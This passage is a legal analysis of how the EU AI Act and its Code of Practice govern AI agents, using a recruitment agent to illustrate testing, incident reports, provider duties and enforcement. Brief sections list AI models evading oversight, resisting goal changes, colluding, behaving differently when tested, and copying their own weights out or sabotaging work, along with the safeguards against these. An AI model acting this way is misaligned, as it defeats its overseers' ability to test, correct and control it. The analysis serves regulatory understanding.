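Recital (b) of the chapter states that the chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but recognises that the assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which people may integrate the model. Otherwise, a provider could test a model only in conversation and learn little about what it does with access to a bank account or a company's database.

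Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, and many of them describe agents:

| Appendix | Sources relevant to agents |
|---|---|
| 1.3.1, capabilities | Operating autonomously (5), learning new tasks (6), long-term planning (7), evading human oversight (9), using tools and computers (13) |
| 1.3.2, tendencies | Resisting changes to its goals or seeking power (8), colluding with other AI (9), failing to coordinate with it (10) |
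| 1.3.3, circumstances | Access to tools (1), level of human oversight (4), interactions with other AI (12) |

Gardhouse and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how the Act handles agents, find that entries such as adaptive learning and collusion closely match the problems agents pose. The provider has to consider whether the listed abilities could contribute to a systemic risk, and deal with that risk if it is unacceptable, but the list itself does not require the provider to limit any of them.

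The most practical provision is Appendix 3.2, which covers bringing out a model's full abilities in tests. A model's performance depends heavily on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it plan, call tools and retry after a mistake. A model that fails a task in a single reply may succeed if it can run code, read the error message and make twenty more attempts.

Under Appendix 3.2, the testers must at least match the methods available to malicious users in the scenario concerned. They must also match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. This context includes integrations that the provider plans or is considering for the model, as well as integrations used with similar models if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

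A provider would therefore be expected to test its model with common tools such as email, a web browser and a code environment. It is less likely to test the software company's combination of an applicant database, web search and rejection emails, because it may not know about it. The results still help the software company, since a model that is easy to mislead in a general browser test will probably also be easy to mislead when it reads applicants' profiles.

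Tests can also fail because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Appendix 3.2 requires methods that minimise this form of deception, and Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That may leave little time for testing agents, because a single task can run for hours and testers need many repetitions to find rare failures.

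The provider must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model qualifies for the lighter treatment or the provider searches early and finds nobody suitable (Appendix 3.5). The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that external model evaluation was still a developing profession and that its methods might be inconsistent at first. The Commission says its AI Office has since invited tenders for technical assistance, including one part on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

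Measure 5.1 gives a few examples of safeguards designed for agents, including ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. An identifier could help the retailer see that an email from an applicant came from another agent. Because these are only examples, a provider can comply without offering any of them.

The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models, and Appendix 4.4 requires measures against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages its work. For example, the provider must run unreleased models in isolated environments and check training data for signs of tampering. For outside attackers, the provider must at least protect against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million to spend.

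The security rules in Commitment 6 do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption makes sense for theft but less sense for sabotage by the model itself, since a fairly weak agent with wide permissions inside the company could still do damage.

### Monitoring and updates after release

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep gathering information about the model's abilities and effects. If the provider sells its own agents, it must monitor the model as part of those products. For agents that other companies build, it can use methods such as user feedback, reporting forms and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

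The provider will therefore know much more about its own agents than about the retailer's. It may see that a model request contained 50 CVs and that the reply contained instructions to send 45 emails, but not whether the surrounding software sent them or a recruiter stopped them. The software company can give the provider more information by reporting unexpected behaviour, but the Code cannot oblige it to.

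Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include "access to additional tools", more computation while the model runs and changes in how companies integrate the model into their systems. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

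This is clearer than the rule on substantial modification for high-risk systems, which doesn't mention tools. But it applies to the provider's model, not to each agent. If the model's provider adds computer use for all customers, it probably needs to do a new assessment. If only the software company connects its agent to a new interview-scoring service, the risk to the Union barely changes and the Model Report can stay as it is.

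### Incident reports

Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, directly or indirectly:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
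| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

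The five-day deadline has no counterpart in Article 73, which governs reports by providers of high-risk systems. Most of the other categories and deadlines are similar, so a single incident can require two reports. If the retailer's agent systematically discriminated against older applicants, the software company would report to the national authority, and the model's provider would report to the AI Office once it knew its model was involved.

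The two companies may need each other's information to explain the incident. The model's provider knows how the model behaves in general, while the software company has the tool calls and their results. Measure 9.1 requires the provider to tell companies that build on its model about any direct reporting channels. The two companies would be wise to agree in their contract which logs they will exchange, since five days is little time to negotiate access after a breach.

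### Who owns, oversees and checks the risk

Such a procedure depends on someone inside the company being able to delay a profitable release. Commitment 8 therefore requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret this commitment and what providers should prioritise. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and combines legal analysis with best practices from other safety-critical industries.

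The report distinguishes four responsibilities, which a provider must also describe in its Framework. Measure 8.1 gives an example of how to allocate them, and a signatory that follows the example, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to meet the measure.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it in the model allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Manages the risk and the response to incidents | Executives who run the risky activity, such as the head of research or product |
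| Support and monitoring | Helps with the assessment and challenges it | An executive without such a business role, such as a chief risk officer |
| Oversight | Supervises the whole process | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Assurance | Checks whether the process is adequate and reports to the board | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

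If the product team wants to let the model operate customers' computers, the head of product owns the risk and cannot pass it to the safety team. The chief risk officer examines whether the tests were realistic. The board committee supervises how the executives decide, and the auditors check whether the company followed its Framework.

The most important safeguard is that the chief risk officer must not also be responsible for research or product development. Otherwise the person who judged the risk of a launch would also benefit from it. The separation has limits, because the risk officer still works for the same chief executive and may own shares in the company. Measure 8.2 is meant to strengthen the position by requiring enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 adds a healthy risk culture. One sign it lists is that the company does not retaliate against people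 who report systemic risks to the authorities.

Small companies can assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee. The report also includes recommendations and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for grading such frameworks. The criteria include much the same roles: an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, a board committee and an internal audit function. Outsiders can use them to compare whether companies' frameworks provide for these roles, but cannot tell from the documents whether a risk officer has ever stopped a release.

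### What outsiders can see

The AI Office receives the Frameworks and Model Reports in full, except for anything national security law requires a provider to remove from a report. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

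METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a full Framework might look like. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the Code. It covers monitoring, external assessors, model reports and the allocation of responsibility. It is a useful template, but not evidence of how actual signatories treat the risks of agents.

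The test results the software company most needs may be in the Model Report, but the Code gives the company no right to see the full version. It has to rely on the public summary and on what it can demand under Article 53.

### Union-wide risk and individual harm

Suppose the model confuses two people with the same name in one of every 5,000 web searches. Its provider could reasonably conclude that this poses no systemic risk, because it threatens neither public safety nor the EU market as a whole. But if the retailer's agent looks up 20,000 applicants a year, it will probably confuse about four of them with someone else. Any of them could miss out on a job as a result, even though the model's provider has done everything Article 55 requires.

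Discrimination is a harder case because small biases can add up. If thousands of employers used agents built on the same model, and the model slightly favoured younger applicants, the combined effect could be very large. The Code mentions risks to non-discrimination among those a provider should consider, and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of risk.

Appendix 1.2.1, however, requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could object that bias doesn't qualify because much weaker models discriminate too. The best reply is that employers delegate recruitment only to models that are good enough to do it, so the scale of the harm depends on advanced capabilities. The Code doesn't settle this, and since bias is not one of the four specified risks, a provider that accepts the objection need not take the analysis further.

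Other harms depend on how a company builds its agent. Even if a model passes every test for loss of control, the software company can still give its agent permission to delete applicants' files and forget to make a backup. The model's provider could not have foreseen that mistake, and under the Code it doesn't have to inspect each customer's product.

Of the obligations in this layer, incident reporting comes closest to addressing harm to individuals, since one person's death is enough to trigger a report. But reporting happens after the harm, and prevention depends mainly on the risk management that Article 9 requires for the agent itself. That requirement protects the retailer's job applicants only because recruitment is a high-risk use. If the accountancy firm's office assistant sends one client's tax file to another, neither Article 9 nor Article 55 would have required anyone to assess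 that danger beforehand, because the assistant is not high-risk and the harm is too small to count as a systemic risk.

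## How duties are divided between model provider, agent provider and deployer

In the example, the software company has to manage the agent's risks because it built the agent and sells it under its own name. After the sale, a reseller or customer can become the agent's provider under the Act without writing any code. A company that trains a licensed model further can also become the provider of that model.

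### Three ways to become an agent's provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16, if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
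- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A staffing agency that sells the software company's agent under its own brand becomes the provider even if it changes only the logo. Article 25(1)(a) lets contracts allocate the duties differently, so the two companies can agree that the software company will keep doing the testing and documentation. It is less clear whether an authority that finds a fault must accept this contract or can still hold the agency responsible.

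The retailer becomes the provider if it makes a change that the software company did not plan for and that affects the agent's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. This can easily happen by accident, because many agents let customers connect new tools in the settings. For example, a retailer that connects a service for scoring interview videos has probably taken over the provider's duties if the software company never assessed that kind of connection. The retailer remains a deployer if the software company tested the service and offers it in its own catalogue. A provider can therefore protect its customers by allowing only tools it has assessed.

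A system's purpose can change without any technical change to the system. In Schnurr's clear example, a company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist. He finds the situation less clear when a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff rank candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. A similar problem arises when university teachers use an assistant to draft exams and sample solutions but grade the answers themselves.

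Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. That would be excessive, but a high threshold would let an employer avoid a provider's duties by having recruiters do informally what a high-risk product does. A sensible test would be what the organisation has decided. If the HR department writes a standard prompt for comparing candidates and tells recruiters to use it for every vacancy, it has given the assistant a new purpose. A recruiter who once pastes two CVs into the assistant against company policy has only misused it.

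The hardest case is a habit that management knows about and tolerates. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to address such gradual shifts. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists value-chain responsibilities among the planned topics, but the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on them by early December 2026.

The vendor's sales material also matters, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, an assistant advertised for any office task is high-risk unless its vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. If an employer ranked job candidates with an assistant whose vendor had not excluded such uses, the employer would remain a deployer and the vendor would be the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising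 it.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, specialised dataset. The software company might fine-tune the licensed language model on past job applications so that it interprets CVs more accurately.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement.

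Suppose the software company has 50,000 past applications, each about 2,000 tokens long including the job description and the recruiter's assessment. Together they contain about 100 million tokens. The company trains the model on them three times, for a total of about 300 million tokens. The table uses the same model as the earlier compute example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

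| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| One third of the original training | 3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 400 billion × 300 million | 7.2 × 10^20 |

The fine-tuning uses 0.002% of the original computation, about 17,000 times less than the criterion. A smaller model trained on the same number of tokens would give the same ratio, because the parameter count appears in both calculations and cancels out. To exceed the criterion, the company would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion applications.

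Training the model on practice tasks takes more computation, because the model has to generate the attempts first. If the company simulated 20,000 recruitments, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 3.2 billion tokens. Generating and training on all of them would take about 10^22 FLOP, still less than a thousandth of the criterion.

Developers often do not disclose how much computation they used for training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines use the threshold for that type of model instead. The limit is then one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

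The criterion therefore mainly affects developers that train a published model on trillions of further tokens. Even then, recital 109 of the Act limits their Article 53 duties to the modification, so they can add information about the new training to the existing documentation.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Training on a few thousand well-chosen examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, while using a tiny fraction of the threshold amount of computation. The Commission could still consider such a change significant, because the threshold is only indicative, but a company relying on it would have little warning.

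The journal article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* treats fine-tuners as a group separate from model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no such role, so a company that fine-tunes a model either becomes its provider or has no duties for it under Chapter V. This gap matters less for high-risk agents, because their providers must test the fine-tuned model as part of the agent.

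Schnurr points out a possible exemption for companies that modify a model significantly but use it only internally. Under recital 97, a model provider's duties do not apply if the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are not affected, and the model poses no systemic risk. An employer that used its own modified model to rank applicants could not rely on this exemption, because the ranking affects their rights.

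### What the original provider must hand over

When another company takes over under Article 25(1), the original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". It must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The AI Omnibus made this duty in Article 25(2) more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now:

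- supply technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The staffing agency could therefore ask how often the agent confuses two applicants with the same name, and request a test account to try the agent on its own CVs. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets, so the software company could probably withhold its source code if the agency can test the agent without it.

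The original provider has no such duty if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not set out where this statement has to appear or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

Under this exception and the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, an employer that puts a general assistant to a high-risk use doesn't receive a handover under Article 25(2), whether or not the vendor excludes such uses. If the vendor consistently excludes them, it owes no help to an employer that ignores the exclusion. If the vendor doesn't exclude them, the assistant is already high-risk, so the employer doesn't become its provider.

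The duty matters more when another company rebrands or substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, because the original provider cannot avoid the duty by forbidding customers to make the system high-risk. It also covers specialised tools whose vendors never considered a high-risk use, such as a document sorter for accountants that a customer starts using to sort CVs.

According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original provider about the change. An original provider with thousands of customers can hardly monitor them all, so it may learn of its duty only when someone asks for the documents.

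### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers companies whose products become part of someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

The AI Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. Parliament's negotiators had pushed to extend cooperation duties to model providers and penalise breaches, as *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in March (Bertuzzi, 2026).

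For the software company, the agreement can fill gaps in the information it receives under Article 53, which says little about how well a model uses tools. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, examines what suppliers may need to share for individual requirements, including risk management, data governance, logging and incident reporting. For the recruitment agent, the agreement with the model's provider should cover at least:

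- known failures in ranking people and calling tools
- test results on bias against groups of applicants
- the model version the agent uses, and how much notice the company gets before a change or withdrawal
- access to a new version for testing before the agent switches to it
- the records each side keeps, and how quickly they exchange them after an incident

A small company has little influence over a large developer's standard terms. Article 25(4) helps because it binds both sides, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. But a developer can refuse to supply companies that build high-risk systems. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse if they find the duties uncertain or excessive, which would leave less choice in areas such as medicine, where AI could be especially valuable.

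Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses. Schnurr therefore considers it unclear whether such a supplier must still assist a customer that has built the supplier's product into a high-risk system. The text does not rule out such a duty, although it would be strange to require a supplier to help a customer break the contract between them. Article 25(5) mentions trade secrets only in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3, although recital 88 protects suppliers' secrets too.

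Often there is another company between the software company and the model's developer, such as a cloud service that rents out models from several developers. The software company then has a contract with the cloud service but perhaps none with the developer. Schnurr describes a similar problem with general assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, whose seller may lack full information about another company's model inside it. The software company should ask the cloud service to obtain the missing information, and it can also invoke Article 53(1)(b) directly against the developer.

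Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. The software company can therefore use an open-source program for reading PDF files without contacting its developers.

General-purpose models are excluded from this exception. A developer that publishes a model's weights may be exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53, but Article 25(4), read literally, still requires it to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk agent on the model. The developer cannot negotiate with each of the thousands of people who may download the model. A licence accompanied by detailed public information might be enough, but this is uncertain. A company that chooses such a model should document its own tests carefully, because it may never get a signed agreement.

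### One recruitment agent in four versions

How duties are divided depends on who trains the model and who decides to use it for recruitment. In the first two versions below, the software company is a start-up that sells its agent to the retailer. In the third, an AI laboratory sells the retailer an agent built on the laboratory's own model. In the fourth, an employer licenses a general assistant, connects it to the mailbox for job applications and has it rank the candidates.

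| Version | Provider of the model | Provider of the agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start-up using a model through an API | Model's developer | Start-up | Retailer |
| 2. Start-up after ordinary fine-tuning | Model's developer | Start-up | Retailer |
| 3. Laboratory using its own model | Laboratory | Laboratory | Retailer |
| 4. Employer repurposing an assistant that was not high-risk | Model's developer | Employer | Employer |

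The next table shows what each role involves in all four versions.

| Role | Main duties | From | Standard or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Articles 53 and, with systemic risk, 55 | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models released earlier) | GPAI Code of Practice |
| Supplier of a model or tool for the agent | Written agreement (Article 25(4)) | 2 December 2027 | Possible model terms from the AI Office |
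| Provider of the agent | Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Commission guidelines, code on marking AI content |
| Provider of the agent | High-risk requirements, quality management, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 | EN 18286 for quality management, other standards unfinished |
| Deployer | Correct use, oversight, monitoring, informing applicants (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | No harmonised standard; the provider's instructions |

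A start-up that builds an agent on a bare model licensed through an API is the agent's provider under the ordinary definition, because it has built a new system. If the API instead gives access to a complete general-purpose system, with its own filters and tools, the start-up becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) by changing the system's purpose. Its duties are the same in both cases, but only in the second can it ask the original provider for information and technical assistance under Article 25(2). Even if the model's developer fully follows the Code of Practice, the start-up still has to show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements.

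After fine-tuning, the start-up is still far below the one-third criterion, so it takes on no new duties under Chapter V, but its duties for the agent increase. Before it trained a model itself, it could argue that Article 10 applied only to its testing data. Now that it has trained one on past applications, those applications must also meet Article 10's quality criteria. If the retailer's recruiters used to favour younger applicants, the start-up has to look for that bias in its training data and address it. The draft standards on datasets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) will be more relevant to it than the Code of Practice.

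The start-up also has to repeat many of its tests, because the developer's results describe the model before fine-tuning. If the agent is already on the market, the fine-tuning may require a new conformity assessment.

**Laboratory using its own model.** The laboratory has the duties of both model provider and agent provider, and the AI Office generally supervises both. It does not need a supplier agreement, and it knows the model's training and failures better than any customer could. However, its safety tests for the model cannot replace those for the agent. A Model Report on cyberattacks and loss of control might not cover how the agent ranks job applicants with career gaps. If a subsidiary sells the agent under its own name, the subsidiary is the agent's provider, and the two companies need a written agreement.

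Suppose a haulage firm with 300 employees uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, although the assistant's vendor has clearly excluded recruitment. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. It must set up a quality management system, write technical documentation for software it did not build, test the ranking, assess the system's conformity and register it.

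The haulage firm also has the weakest claim to information. The vendor's exclusion removes its duty to hand over information under Article 25(2), and Article 25(4) is of doubtful help. Article 53(1)(b) benefits companies that integrate a model into their AI systems, but the firm has only reused a finished system. It would be better off buying an agent that another company has already assessed for recruitment. That seems reasonable for the applicants, since the firm cannot test the ranking properly.

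If the employer were a city council, it would also have to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission presents a draft questionnaire for this assessment in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

An employer that starts using the assistant to rank candidates before 2 December 2027 might benefit from the grace period for existing high-risk systems, but it would have to show that it had put the assistant into service for recruitment before that date.

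### Agents made up of other agents

Suppose the start-up divides its agent into an orchestrator that plans the work and three sub-agents, one each for reading CVs, searching the web and writing emails. Each part might meet the definition of an AI system on its own, and the Act does not specify where one system ends and the next begins. But Article 25(4) refers to AI systems integrated into a high-risk AI system, so one system can contain another.

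It makes most sense to count each product placed on the market as one system, rather than each model or prompt inside it. If the start-up sells the orchestrator and its sub-agents as one product, they form one system and need one conformity assessment. If it adds a translation agent from another company, that agent is a second system inside the first, with its own provider, but the start-up remains responsible for the recruitment agent as a whole.

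Schnurr gives the example of a financial adviser agent that orchestrates four sub-agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation. If each of the five agents in a comparable high-risk system uses a model from a different developer, the provider needs five supplier agreements. The provider also has to test ten connections if every agent can communicate with every other, or four if the sub-agents communicate only with the orchestrator.

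Testing each model separately is not enough, because new behaviour can arise when the models interact. In the recruitment agent, the CV reader might mark a foreign degree as "unconfirmed", and the orchestrator might treat this as "no degree". Each model could pass its own tests while the agent as a whole rejected qualified applicants.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no company sells the agents as one system. The retailer might buy a ranking agent from one company and connect it to an interview scheduler from another. If the retailer passes only the names of shortlisted candidates to the scheduler, it probably remains a deployer. If it also feeds the candidates' response times back into the ranking, it has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider of the ranking agent. Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the providers of the components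 and the company that orchestrates them.

An applicant's agent may also write to the retailer's agent. Neither agent is integrated into the other, so nobody has to assess the pair as a single system. The start-up still has to consider these exchanges, because the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems.

### Tools that outsiders run

The recruitment agent depends on a search engine and other online services while it works. Schnurr notes that a written agreement with such a service is particularly hard to obtain, because those running it may not know that a high-risk agent is using it. The open-source exception rarely helps, because being free to use does not make a website software under an open-source licence.

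It would be more sensible to read Article 25(4) as covering services the start-up has chosen and built in, such as a paid search API, but not pages the agent happens to read. Otherwise, the start-up might need an agreement with every website that appears in its search results. An applicant's online profile, for example, is closer to input data than to a component. For the search API, the standard terms of service could count as a written agreement if they cover the information the start-up needs.

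Even a good agreement would not transfer the start-up's duties to the search company. If the search returns the wrong person's profile and the agent lowers an applicant's score, the start-up has to explain to the authority why the agent did not check whose profile it was. The start-up may be able to claim compensation from the search company under their contract.

The new fines may not apply to the search company, because they cover "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies an ordinary online service. The start-up therefore has good reason to avoid tools whose suppliers will not tell it about errors and changes.

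### Two proposals for organising the work

*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by the think tank The Future Society, proposes a division of responsibilities for agents. It groups the necessary measures into risk assessment, transparency tools, technical deployment controls and human oversight. Model providers would build the basic infrastructure, agent providers would adapt it to their products, and deployers would apply the rules in operation.

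For an emergency stop in the recruitment agent, the model provider could make it possible to interrupt a running request. The start-up would decide what happens to rejections waiting to be sent, and the retailer would choose who may press the stop button.

Nannini and colleagues propose twelve steps for the agent's provider. The provider first inventories what the agent does and whom it affects, and only then classifies the agent. In the ninth step, it identifies the other EU laws that apply. For the recruitment agent, these would include the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, because the agent reads a mailbox. The provider coordinates the work under all these laws through its quality management system.

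The Future Society proposes who should do what, while Nannini and colleagues set out twelve steps for a single company to follow in order. The start-up could use both, first listing its tools and models and then deciding what it needs from each supplier. But The Future Society relies on the model's provider to build infrastructure for everyone else, whereas Nannini and colleagues want the agent's provider to enforce limits outside the model. The second approach is safer for a start-up, because the Code of Practice mentions safeguards for agents only as examples and the start-up cannot force the model's provider to build them.

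Neither proposal suits the haulage firm well. The firm is both the agent's provider and its deployer, so no specialised company adapts the model provider's tools for it, and it probably has no engineers to carry out the twelve steps.

The Future Society's report predates the Code of Practice and the AI Omnibus. From December 2027, the amended Article 25(4) will partly put the report's idea of shared responsibility into law by requiring suppliers of models for high-risk agents to agree on the assistance they provide. Nannini and colleagues quote the report's prediction that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Most of the standards are unfinished, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

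The twelve steps are based on the November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus and on draft standards from January 2026. Providers now have until December 2027 to complete the steps that concern high-risk requirements, and the quality management draft has become EN 18286. Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, although co-author Adam Leon Smith's online summary gives October 2027 as the date for full compliance. A provider that follows the steps should also record in its inventory who supplies each model and tool, what its agreement with the supplier covers and how much notice the supplier gives before a change.

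## Who supervises agents and how the rules are enforced

If the retailer's agent rejects older applicants without good reason, which authority investigates its provider depends largely on whether the provider also developed the agent's language model. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises all general-purpose models and some agents, mainly those provided by the developer of the model they use. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other agents.

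### How the Act divides the work

Article 88(1), reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 88 AI Act*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", the chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. If a Dutch authority suspects that a model provider is withholding information from the software company, it can only ask the Commission to act, because it cannot fine the provider for breaching Chapter V.

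For AI systems, the division follows Article 75, which the AI Omnibus rewrote. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over two groups of systems, so national authorities cannot bring their own cases against the providers:

- systems based on a GPAI model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services

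The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts
- systems for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III)
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions, insofar as the systems fall under Article 74(6)
- systems for the administration of justice (point 8 of Annex III)

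Under an exception for critical infrastructure, a national authority supervises a laboratory's agent for managing the safety of a power grid, even if the laboratory trained the model itself. The *Article 75* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu omits this exception.

The third exception depends on who provides the system. If a bank develops both a language model and a credit-scoring agent, its national financial supervisor oversees the agent, but if a laboratory sells such an agent to a bank, the AI Office remains responsible. The reference to Article 74(6) is odd, because that paragraph deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, it would leave police and border authorities with no exception. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, and it would rarely matter for police forces, since few are likely to train a general-purpose model.

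The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The retailer therefore remains under its national authority whichever agent it buys. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises agents that EU institutions use.

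### Powers over models

The AI Office usually begins by using Article 91 to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. The provider must then give access through an API or other technical means, which can include the source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

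Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, so the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can have a laboratory add a safeguard against loss of control. An evaluation takes time and technical staff. The Commission does not need an evaluation to fine a laboratory for a past breach of Article 55.

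Those fines come from Article 101. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have done one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to answer a request under Article 91, or answered it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
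- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- refused access to the model for an evaluation

Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. Article 94 gives model providers further procedural rights.

### Powers over a laboratory's own agents

The AI Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75d, which set out the AI Office's powers over the systems in Article 75(1). They do not cover models, which fall under separate provisions such as Article 101. The two sets of powers are easy to confuse because the same office uses both, often against the same company.

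The AI Office can ask for information about an agent by simple request or by formal decision. The provider may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the answer must not be misleading. It has to reply to a formal decision. The AI Office can also order access to the agent and require the provider to keep relevant data, such as the logs of a disputed recruitment.

It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, using the police if needed. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.

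The AI Office can search a laboratory's Dublin office over its recruitment agent but not over its model alone, because Articles 88 to 94, which cover general-purpose models, contain no power to enter premises. Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This seems broad enough to cover a later case about the model, although the laboratory would surely object if the agent had only been a pretext. An inspection will not reach servers and staff outside the EU.

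An investigation ends when the AI Office closes it, makes the company's own commitments binding (Article 75b), or decides that the company has breached the Act (Article 75c). Before adopting a non-compliance decision, the Office must present its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It must publish commitments and non-compliance decisions, with the company's name and any penalty.

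To enforce a decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about EUR 1.4 million a day for a laboratory with EUR 10 billion in annual turnover. The wording also mentions annual turnover, but 5% of that every day would be absurd. A laboratory may therefore pay more for each day it delays its answers about an agent. Article 101 provides no daily penalties for models, so delaying answers about a model risks a single fine later.

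### Powers of national authorities

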